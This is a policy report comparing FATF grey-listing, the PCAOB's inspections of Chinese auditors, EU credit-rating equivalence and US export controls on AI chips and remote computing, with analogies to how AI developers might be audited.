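FATF may change Vietnam's status. It has told Vietnam to show tangible improvements by February 2027 and will consider next steps if Vietnam does not.

To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and then host at least five reviewers, normally for two days. The reviewers meet ministers, officials and private firms, and check that the reforms are working and likely to last. The visit requirement can be a serious obstacle. In 2014 FATF judged that Syria and Yemen had substantially completed their plans on paper, but war kept the reviewers away, and both countries are still on the list.

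### Two countries that got off the list

FATF added Côte d'Ivoire to its grey list on 25 October 2024. The government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). It then tightened bank supervision and made it easier to find out who owned a company. Police made more use of financial intelligence, and the authorities investigated and prosecuted more cases. On 19 June 2026 FATF judged that the country had substantially completed the plan, so the site visit could go ahead. FATF took Côte d'Ivoire off the list on 30 October.

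After a poor evaluation in 2021, South Africa's parliament amended a set of financial laws in December 2022, but FATF still put the country on its grey list in February 2023, with a plan of 22 actions. Many of them required results, such as a sustained increase in prosecutions for complex money laundering and more police requests for financial intelligence. A government can pass a law in a few weeks, but sustained increases take longer to show. FATF removed South Africa from the list on 24 October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, as Rosemont's *FATF* (2025) records.

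Both countries spent at least two years on the list, roughly as long as Mexico spent in the FAA's lower category. Unlike Mexican airlines, an Ivorian company did not know exactly what it had lost, because each foreign bank could respond to the listing in its own way.

### Who restricts the money

Under American law, grey-listing alone doesn't oblige US banks to apply enhanced checks to every customer connected with the listed country. But banks must consider how well a foreign bank's home country supervises it, and the list is an obvious place to look. Outside the US, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2026), in *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, also encourages firms to include the listed countries' risks in their assessments, while acknowledging that FATF doesn't call for enhanced checks.

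The EU goes further by legally requiring banks to apply enhanced checks to dealings with countries on its own high-risk list. The European Commission relies heavily on FATF's lists to compile it, so a FATF warning that carries no obligation itself can lead to a legal duty for EU banks. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) notes that the EU and the UK have both used the grey list as well as the black list for their own purposes. In June 2025 the Commission added Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Monaco and seven other countries to the EU list, as The Brussels Times' *Money laundering* reports.

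The EU also sets its own timetable for removing countries from its list. FATF removed the United Arab Emirates from the grey list in February 2024, but the European Parliament blocked the Commission's first attempt to remove the country from the EU list, where it stayed for more than a year after FATF's decision. National lists can also lead to trade litigation. Panama, for example, challenged Argentina's list of non-cooperating countries at the World Trade Organization.

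Banks often do more than the law requires. A bank in Abidjan that wants to send dollars abroad needs an account at a larger foreign bank, its correspondent. The correspondent has to understand the Ivorian bank's business and monitor its transactions. A grey-listing makes this work more expensive and the correspondent more worried about being fined. If the account brings in little money, the cheapest solution is to close it, which the industry calls de-risking. Honest customers then lose the ability to make payments through the account along with the launderers, and the Ivorian bank usually gets no hearing comparable to the one EU law gives an airline before a ban.

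Something similar could happen if governments published a grey list of countries with weak AI oversight and merely advised data-centre operators to be careful. An operator might turn away every small developer from those countries, because checking each one would cost more than the developer would pay in rent.

### How much money stays away?

The best-known estimate of the loss comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, of which FATF had grey-listed 28. In simplified form, their model is:

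capital inflow = (effect of listing × L) + controls + the country's usual inflow + error

L is 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise. Choosing the controls is hard because investors also respond to interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and much else. Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables and narrowed them down using lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. They ran it once to find variables that predict capital inflows and again to find variables that predict a listing, then put both sets into an ordinary regression.

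They found that inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. They measured each quarter's inflow against that quarter's GDP, so a country with an annual output of $40 billion would receive about $760 million less per quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

The figure is less reliable than it looks. Quarters with a listing made up only 0.7% of the sample, and counting just one quarter on either side of the announcement lowered the estimate to 4.8%. The paper also cites several earlier studies that found little or no effect. One earlier study that did find an effect used records from SWIFT, the bank messaging network, and showed that other countries sent 7 to 10% fewer payments to a country after its listing. The weak institutions that put a country on the list may also drive investors away,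 and no choice of measured controls can fully rule this out.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) also used machine learning to select controls, but estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For the $40 billion economy, that is a loss of $130 million to $260 million a quarter. As a check, they compared flows immediately before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

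The two papers measure slightly different things. Lagarda and Verastegui estimated only the extra effect of the official listing and deliberately excluded whatever banks and investors had already done during the evaluation, so a country's total loss could be larger than their figure. Even so, the gap between the two papers' results is wide enough that 7.6% looks more like the top of the range than a typical result. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflow returned after a country left the list, probably because banks find it costly to rebuild closed relationships. If that applies to Côte d'Ivoire, the listing will continue to affect its banks for some time.

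The prospect of losing money may matter as much as the actual loss, because an alarming estimate can influence a finance minister who believes it, even if it is wrong. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study for the German development agency GIZ, describes how businesses and civil society groups used the threat of economic damage to press their governments to comply.

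FATF does get countries to reform. By October 2024 it had publicly identified 112 countries and territories and had removed 85 of them after they made the necessary changes, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, says that many countries leave the grey list within five years. This record is better evidence of influence than any from ICAO's repeat audits, since most of these governments completed plans that FATF had written with them. But FATF also decides when a plan is complete, so the count doesn't measure how much money laundering has fallen.

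### Criticisms, and what FATF has changed

Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs. FATF responds that it now rates results as well as laws, and sends reviewers before removing a country from its list. These checks work reasonably well against a government that passes a law and doesn't enforce it, but less well against one that brings easy prosecutions because its action plan calls for more of them.

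Poor countries' more basic complaint is that they fail because they lack staff and money. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low. With such results, almost all of these countries would meet the criteria for review. Grey-listing can also hurt them more because, U4 warns, it may reduce the foreign aid on which many of them depend.

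FATF accepts much of this. It expects its 2024 reforms to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in the present round, and in October 2026 its members agreed to introduce tailored assessments for such countries, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. But FATF's *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions* argues that global safeguards are only as strong as the weakest country's measures, and if that is true, sparing the weakest countries leaves a gap. FATF is assuming that too little money can be laundered through a small financial system to matter much. A body that audited countries' AI oversight, as Trager and colleagues propose, could not safely make the same assumption about small countries, because a small country can host a large data centre.

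Banks have closed charities' accounts or delayed their transfers to risky places, and some governments have used FATF's standards as an excuse to control charities. Türkiye passed a law in December 2020 that gave its interior ministry new powers over civil society groups, and presented it as a response to FATF. In 2023, FATF rewrote its Recommendation on non-profit organisations to ask for focused and proportionate measures. Asianet Newsable's *FATF removes Algeria, Namibia; adds Bosnia, Iraq to monitoring list* (2026) reports that FATF also says extra checks on Myanmar should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or the money that migrants send home. But banks still have a reason to refuse legitimate payments, because they are rarely penalised for doing so and can be fined if they let a bad payment through.

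The last criticism is that members bargain over who goes on the lists. The numerical criteria limit bargaining at the start, because a country with 15 bad ratings goes to the review group without any government having to accuse it. Governments have more room to bargain later. If the reviewers can't agree that a country has finished its plan, and the plenary can't reach consensus either, the country stays on the list. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan had stayed on the grey list because of India's efforts. Pakistan took this as proof that the process was political. Jaishankar may have been exaggerating for a friendly audience, and FATF did release Pakistan in October 2022, after it had completed 34 actions under two plans.

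The need for consensus can also protect a country from being listed. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia. Blacklisting would require consensus, and Russia is still on neither the blacklist nor the grey list.

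## When do financial regulators rely on foreign auditors and rating agencies?

American securities regulators rely on a foreign auditor only if their own inspectors can examine its work. The EU accepts foreign credit ratings more readily. Its banks may use one if an affiliate of the rating agency inside the EU vouches for it, or if the European Commission considers the foreign country's rules equivalent to the EU's. The American approach led to a long dispute with China, which eased in 2022 after Congress threatened to end trading in the shares of about 200 Chinese companies. Congress wrote that consequence into law, so the companies knew what it would be, whereas an Ivorian company had to guess at the consequences when FATF listed its country.

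### How China kept American inspectors out

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. The company pays the firm, so the firm has a reason to be lenient. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress kept this arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found, and decide whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies must accept the same inspections.

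Chinese officials wouldn't let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspect audit papers in China. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the country's stock market regulator, limited foreign access to the papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began pilot inspections in 2016, but the PCAOB soon concluded that China was still withholding too much.

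In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain with shares on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The next month the Senate passed a bill to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row (Shen, 2020). The bill became law that December as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act.

Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority is preventing complete inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, then identifies the companies that used the affected auditors. If it identifies a company for the required number of consecutive years, it must ban trading in the company's shares on exchanges and over the counter. The company can end a first ban by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect, but a second ban lasts at least five years.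 The SEC cannot exempt a company because it is important or well run.

In December 2021 the US audit regulator, the PCAOB (2021), determined that Chinese authorities were preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. China's securities regulator, the CSRC, complained in a statement carried by China's State Council that the PCAOB's report did not reflect its efforts objectively. Over the following year the SEC conclusively identified more than 170 companies as using auditors that the PCAOB could not fully inspect, according to National Law Review. The first trading bans would have come in 2024.

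### What the 2022 protocol allowed

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The text is not public, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so outsiders have to rely on each side's summary. In the table, the American account comes from the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) and the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. The Chinese account comes from *Fact Check*, in the state magazine Beijing Review, and from a CSRC statement published by Mondo Visione, *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress* (2022).

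| Question | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the files? | The PCAOB alone, without consulting China | Both sides plan inspections after "thorough communication" |
| How do inspectors get the papers? | They see complete papers and keep what they need | The Chinese regulator obtains the papers and passes them on |
| Who attends interviews? | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
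| What about sensitive data? | Nothing is redacted, but inspectors may only view some of it | Personal data and similar material get separate treatment under Chinese law |

Both accounts can be true. A Chinese official can deliver documents without removing any, and sit through an interview without answering for the witness. Miller Canfield, another law firm, describes terms under which PCAOB staff could question witnesses directly and bring their own stenographers. But an official who handles every document also learns what interests the inspectors, and a junior accountant may say less with the official in the room. The Congressional Research Service warned that China could use its role to slow or influence inspections.

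The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement before accepting it. According to its December fact sheet, the PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It picked the kinds of audits that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It added one audit after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The inspectors demanded two large transfers of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, and China met both deadlines.

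On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 determination, which Winston & Strawn explains reset the count of years toward a ban to zero. In a statement reproduced by CCH, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, carefully said that China had complied "at least in 2022". Two weeks later Congress shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, so China would have less time if it obstructed inspectors again.

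### Seven bad audits out of eight

The PCAOB published its first results in May 2023. Seven of the eight audits had unacceptable deficiencies, as Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week. These were all four of KPMG Huazhen's audits and three of PwC's four. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it inspected worldwide in 2022. A deficiency of this type means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

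Eight audits are too few to establish a deficiency rate for China. Even if the PCAOB had chosen them at random, finding deficiencies in seven of the eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. It instead chose risky and complicated audits, which makes the rate look worse. The PCAOB said such results were normal for a first inspection.

None of the companies lost its listing over these results, because the Act penalises only a refusal to allow inspections. The PCAOB deals with poor results separately. It gives a firm a year to fix weaknesses in its quality control, and publishes them if the firm doesn't. It can also fine or bar firms. In November 2023 it fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because staff had cheated on internal training tests.

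A government could use the same kind of condition for AI by refusing to admit models from countries that keep its inspectors out. It could do this without an agreed standard for how safe a model must be, but the condition would also let in dangerous models from any country that allowed inspections.

### Why China gave way

The PCAOB had to decide whether it had access, using three published criteria, and the ban would follow automatically if it did not. The automatic step mattered because a ban would also have hurt American investors who owned the shares, so an official with a choice might have been tempted to postpone it.

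China also stood to lose a great deal. The SEC put the market value of the roughly 200 companies at $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Their owners would not have lost all of that, since the businesses would have kept operating and some, such as Alibaba, already traded in Hong Kong. But American exchanges offered far more capital than Hong Kong, and many smaller companies had no second listing.

The US made a comparatively narrow demand, asking for auditors' files and testimony, which it already got in more than 50 jurisdictions, and not for changes to China's accounting standards or economic policy. The three-year count also gave China time to negotiate, while investors reacted long before any ban. In March 2022 the SEC named the first five companies, and Chinese shares in New York fell sharply. On 16 March a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He said talks with American regulators had made progress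 and China still supported foreign listings. The CSRC began helping with the PCAOB's document requests in April, four months before the protocol.

That sequence suggests that the Act worked, and both the PCAOB and the Congressional Research Service think it did. But China had made offers before the Act became law. According to its State Council, it sent the PCAOB the fourth version of a proposal for joint inspections on 4 August 2020, after the Senate had passed the bill. China was also trying to reassure investors in 2022 because its crackdown on technology companies and its pandemic lockdowns had driven down share prices.

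Another explanation is that China gave up less than it seemed to. On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the protocol, five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, said they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which removed some of the most sensitive cases. The Congressional Research Service noted in September that the PCAOB's first selection included no companies managed by the central government. This seems to conflict with the PCAOB's later statement that it had examined large state-owned enterprises, but the selection may have changed, or those enterprises may have belonged to provincial governments.

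The Act probably explains why China gave access to unredacted papers, after refusing for more than a decade, and why it did so when it did. This episode is weaker evidence that a threat would make China disclose something it considers truly secret. A demand for a leading AI developer's model weights, for instance, would not be narrow.

### New demands since 2025

The PCAOB has become weaker. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but Senate budget rules blocked the attempt. Its chair, Erica Williams, left that July. On her last day the PCAOB permanently barred Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm that had worked on Luckin Coffee's accounts, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). Cornerstone Research counts 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before she left and five after. The SEC then cut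 the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) reports.

The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who took office in February 2026, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients. He said this could lead to more inspections of individual audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, describes a shift of focus from individual files to firms' systems of quality control. This could be efficient if the firm is honest, but relying on a dishonest firm's account of its own problems seems a poor use of inspectors' right to choose any file.

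A 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog also doubts that a recent sharp fall in deficiencies at the four largest firms reflects better auditing, partly because the PCAOB has not explained the fall. If inspectors have become more lenient, China's promise of complete access provides less assurance, even if China keeps it.

American politicians want more than access. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be a main issue for the new board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). MLex's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* reports that he said its members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In March all 13 Republicans and five Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee asked him to restrict Chinese companies' access to American capital,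 according to World Journal's *美參院銀行委員會兩黨領袖致函SEC 促限制中企在美上市*. They objected particularly to a legal structure in which foreign shareholders have contracts with a Chinese business instead of owning it. The year before, Republican finance officials from 21 states had asked the SEC to consider delisting Chinese companies.

In July two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to act against companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The list had just grown by 65 names, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). The lawmakers cited the 2020 Act as one of the SEC's powers, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers seek curbs on Chinese companies trading in American markets*. However, a company's military links don't affect whether inspectors can read its auditor's files.

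A company can't meet these demands by opening its auditor's files. If the SEC delisted Chinese companies for such reasons, China would have less to gain from continuing to admit inspectors. The threat of delisting is also weakening somewhat because fewer Chinese companies are listing in the US, though those already listed still have plenty to lose. United Daily News counted only three new Chinese listings in the US so far in 2026, after regulators in both countries had tightened their requirements.

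But the agreement was still working in October 2026, when Logothetis spent four days in China. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). He was the first PCAOB chair to visit the mainland for this purpose, and he insisted that standards there would be no lower than elsewhere, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The 2022 inspectors had worked from Hong Kong, so physical access seems, if anything, to have improved.

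### How the EU accepts foreign credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. EU rules use ratings to help set, for example, how much capital a bank must hold against a bond. Under Regulation 1060/2009, banks and insurers may use a rating for such purposes only if it comes from an agency registered with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) or is a foreign rating that qualifies in one of two ways.

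The first is endorsement, in which a registered agency in the EU takes responsibility for a rating that a company in the same group has produced abroad. The EU agency must be able to show ESMA that the foreign company's work meets standards at least as strict as the EU's. The foreign company also needs a home supervisor that has a cooperation agreement with ESMA. If something goes wrong, ESMA can fine the EU agency instead of having to pursue a company in New York or Sydney. An AI developer could offer something similar by making its European subsidiary legally responsible for tests that the parent company ran at home.

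An agency without a European affiliate needs the other arrangement, equivalence plus certification. The European Commission can declare a country's law and supervision equivalent to the EU's if the country registers and continuously supervises rating agencies, has similar binding rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, and forbids officials to interfere with the content of ratings. An agency from that country can then apply to ESMA for a certificate. The certificate covers only ratings of foreign borrowers and securities, and agencies that are important to the stability of EU markets cannot use it.

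The Commission can also withdraw equivalence. The EU tightened its own rules in 2013, and in July 2019 the Commission repealed its decisions on Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore because they had not tightened theirs to match. This did little practical damage because the large agencies could still use endorsement. An agency can meet the endorsement standard through its own internal rules even if its home country's law is weaker.

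### When the rated party pays

Regulators who use endorsement or equivalence assume that a properly supervised rating agency gives an honest opinion. Before 2008, American regulators relied on ratings from agencies under much lighter supervision, with disastrous results.

Banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them, and sold securities that paid out from the pool. They divided each pool into slices, with the lowest slice taking the first losses. The top slice could earn the best rating, AAA, even if many of the borrowers were risky, as long as they didn't all default together. Some banks then pooled slices from different deals and divided the new pools into slices too.

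Suppose a pool holds ten such slices, each with a 5% chance of default, and investors in the new top slice lose money only if at least four default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.1%. If the slices all depend on house prices, so that all ten default together or not at all, the chance is 5%, nearly fifty times as high. The agencies' models relied heavily on data from years of rising prices and underestimated the risk of slices defaulting together.

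American law gave banks a reason to want the AAA grade whether or not they believed it was accurate. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.6 million to hold AAA securities made from the same mortgages.

The bank that created a security also chose the agency and paid for the rating, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. A few large banks supplied most of the business, so an agency that was too strict could lose an important customer to a rival. In 2007 an analyst at one agency told a colleague that the agency would rate a deal even if cows had structured it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

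Payment by the issuer can explain only part of the failure of mortgage ratings, because companies also paid for the ratings of their ordinary bonds, and those held up much better. An agency rated bonds for thousands of companies, so it depended little on any one of them. Outsiders could also read a company's accounts, whereas few investors had the data or the patience to check a pool of 5,000 mortgages. Auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they have been subject to PCAOB inspection since 2002. The SEC gained comparable powers over rating agencies only in 2007, after the agencies had issued most of the bad ratings. Many AI developers likewise choose and pay the firms that assess their models.

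### Taking ratings out of American law

In 2010 Congress tried to end the government's dependence on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to replace them in its regulations with another measure of creditworthiness. Replacing them took much longer than the year Congress had allowed for reviewing the rules. The SEC removed ratings from its main rule on money-market funds in 2015 and from its rules on share offerings only in 2023.

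The same Act made rating agencies more liable for ratings that appeared in a prospectus, so in July 2010 the agencies refused to let sellers print them. An SEC rule required sellers of some securities to print the ratings, so those sellers could not legally go ahead. Ford's finance company postponed a bond sale, and the SEC suspended its rule within days.

Bank regulators replaced ratings of pooled loans with a formula based on how many of the loans are in arrears and how much loss the lower slices can absorb. Nobody can pay for a better result from this formula, but it treats two pools alike if they have the same arrears, even when one lender was far more careless than the other. The EU aimed to remove ratings from its law by 2020 if it could find suitable alternatives, but it still uses them. The Federal Reserve returned to credit ratings in the spring of 2020, when it offered to buy companies'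 bonds and had only weeks to decide which companies were sound enough.

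## Which audit conditions already apply to AI chips and remote computing?

US restrictions on the supply of AI chips depend on somebody checking the chip, the buyer or the buyer's customers, but few of these checks are audits. An independent laboratory has to test certain chips before they go to China, and American officials sometimes visit the sites where exported chips are supposed to be. Otherwise the government relies mainly on what exporters and data centres declare. The rules are meant to keep computing power from China and other rivals, so a developer with reckless safety practices can pass every check if it comes from an acceptable country.

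### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides who needs a licence to export American technology that has both civilian and military uses. An exporter first looks up its product on a control list, which has separate categories for advanced AI chips and for the servers that contain them. The need for a licence then depends on the destination, the user and the use. BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group A:5 consists mostly of close allies, and Group D:5 consists of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

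BIS announces in advance how strictly it will review each kind of license application. A presumption of denial means it will almost certainly refuse. Under case-by-case review, the exporter has a real chance of approval but no guarantee. Exceptions also let an exporter ship without applying if it meets certain conditions.

American law still applies to chips after they leave the United States. A Singaporean company needs permission to send Nvidia chips on to China, which is called a "reexport", and a Malaysian company needs permission to transfer them to a restricted user within Malaysia.

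The law covers chips that have never been in the US. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology, software or equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Nearly every advanced AI chip fits that description, and the rule still applies when the chip is put into a foreign-made server. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia can therefore break American law without dealing with an American company. BIS would struggle to prosecute the owner, but it can cut off the owner's future supply of chips.

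### The worldwide scheme that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Japan and the UK, that could have received chips without one. Many other countries would have had a national cap on the chips they could receive, and the most sensitive would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also let exporters send a buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip power in US export rules.

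A data-centre operator could have avoided much of this by becoming a "validated end user". A company from the US or certain allied countries could apply for a single approval to build almost anywhere. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the US and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country, such as India. Companies from other countries could apply for approval to build at specified places and up to a specified size.

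BIS gave approved operators until 15 January 2026 to meet its baseline security requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) says that reviewers of ordinary licence applications would also have considered the security measures the buyer agreed to, along with the quantity of computing power and the sensitivity of the destination.

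If BIS had carried this out, many operators' access to chips would have depended on an outsider's judgment of their security. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. No operator had to prove that it met the security requirements. BIS formally rescinded the rule and the special approval for data centres in November 2026.

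### A laboratory test for chips going to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed license applications to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China with a presumption of denial. It then began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions.

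One condition is a product test, in which an independent laboratory in the US must check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory can test a representative sample that it chooses. It measures the chip's processing performance, its memory and the speed of its connections to other chips, and certifies that none of these exceeds the figures in the licence application.

The laboratory must be headquartered in the US and have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale. It may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. The exporter still chooses and pays the laboratory, as banks chose and paid rating agencies before 2008. But a laboratory is much less able to favor its customer than a rating agency was, because it certifies a few numbers that others could re-measure. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

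A laboratory in Texas can't tell who will use the chips in Shanghai, so BIS relies on the exporter, which must certify that no military user will get the chips or remote access to them. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security, pass on the buyer's own account of how it screens customers, and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of relevant parts of these statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but no independent auditor has to visit the buyer.

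The rule also limits the volume of exports. For each product:

computing power sent to China and Macau ≤ 50% of computing power shipped to customers for use in the US

If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the US since the chip's launch, it could send at most 200,000 to China. It would also have to show that the sales would not delay any American customer's order. These conditions protect American buyers' supply and America's lead over China, and they don't depend on how carefully the Chinese buyer behaves.

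### Approved companies in the United Arab Emirates

In July 2026 BIS promoted the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to Group A:5, but it kept the licence requirement for advanced chips unless the recipient and all the users are on an approved list (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The list includes the UAE's government agencies, but not its state-owned companies. It also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI are among the eight.

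The only Emirati companies on the list are G42, an AI and cloud-computing group in Abu Dhabi, and its subsidiary Core42. BIS approved both for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list.

Other Emirati companies can also apply. BIS decides within 30 days, according to Mondaq, and considers US national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its past record. This review resembles an audit of a company, but The National Law Review found no BIS guidance on what an applicant has to show. Without a published standard, a company can't know in advance whether it will pass, and outsiders can't tell whether BIS treated two applicants alike.

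BIS also had to assess the UAE itself. It praised the country's trade control system, and it has an export control officer stationed there who works with the local authorities. But it justified the promotion partly by the UAE's military cooperation against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the US. A country with equally good export controls but less to offer the US might not have been promoted. The FAA, by contrast, is supposed to rate a country's aviation oversight without considering how much that country invests in the US.

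### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

Under these controls, a Chinese company could not freely buy the most advanced chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres grew up in Southeast Asia to serve such customers, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

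The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Group D:5 country, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin is restricted.

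The rule also covers middlemen. If an independent Irish company rents the chips to train models for a Chinese one, the exporter may need a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or content to users, as shopping sites and social media do, but someone must report the arrangement to BIS.

#### What 12 million TPP means

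BIS calculates a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's figures for its peak speed:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre triggers the rule if it lets restricted companies use 758 or more H100s. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72, are enough to trigger it.

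This limit is low. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, more than twenty times the limit. A Chinese company with 757 H100s can train a modest model or run a good one for many users, but would take far too long to train a frontier model.

The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies use, whatever the size of the data centre. A site with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without a licence. The operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would work well for running many copies of a finished model but poorly for training one large model, which needs closely connected chips.

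The rule does not cover data centres in the US, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without triggering it.

#### Checking the customer's customers

BIS expects a chip exporter to find out how the data centre receiving the chips checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

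Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 2,000 chips but says it must keep its customers' ownership confidential. The seller now has to treat the order as if it knew the chips were for a Chinese company. It can apply for a licence, find out who owns the customers some other way, or refuse the sale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore advises data centres, even those in allied countries, to review their customers' ownership.

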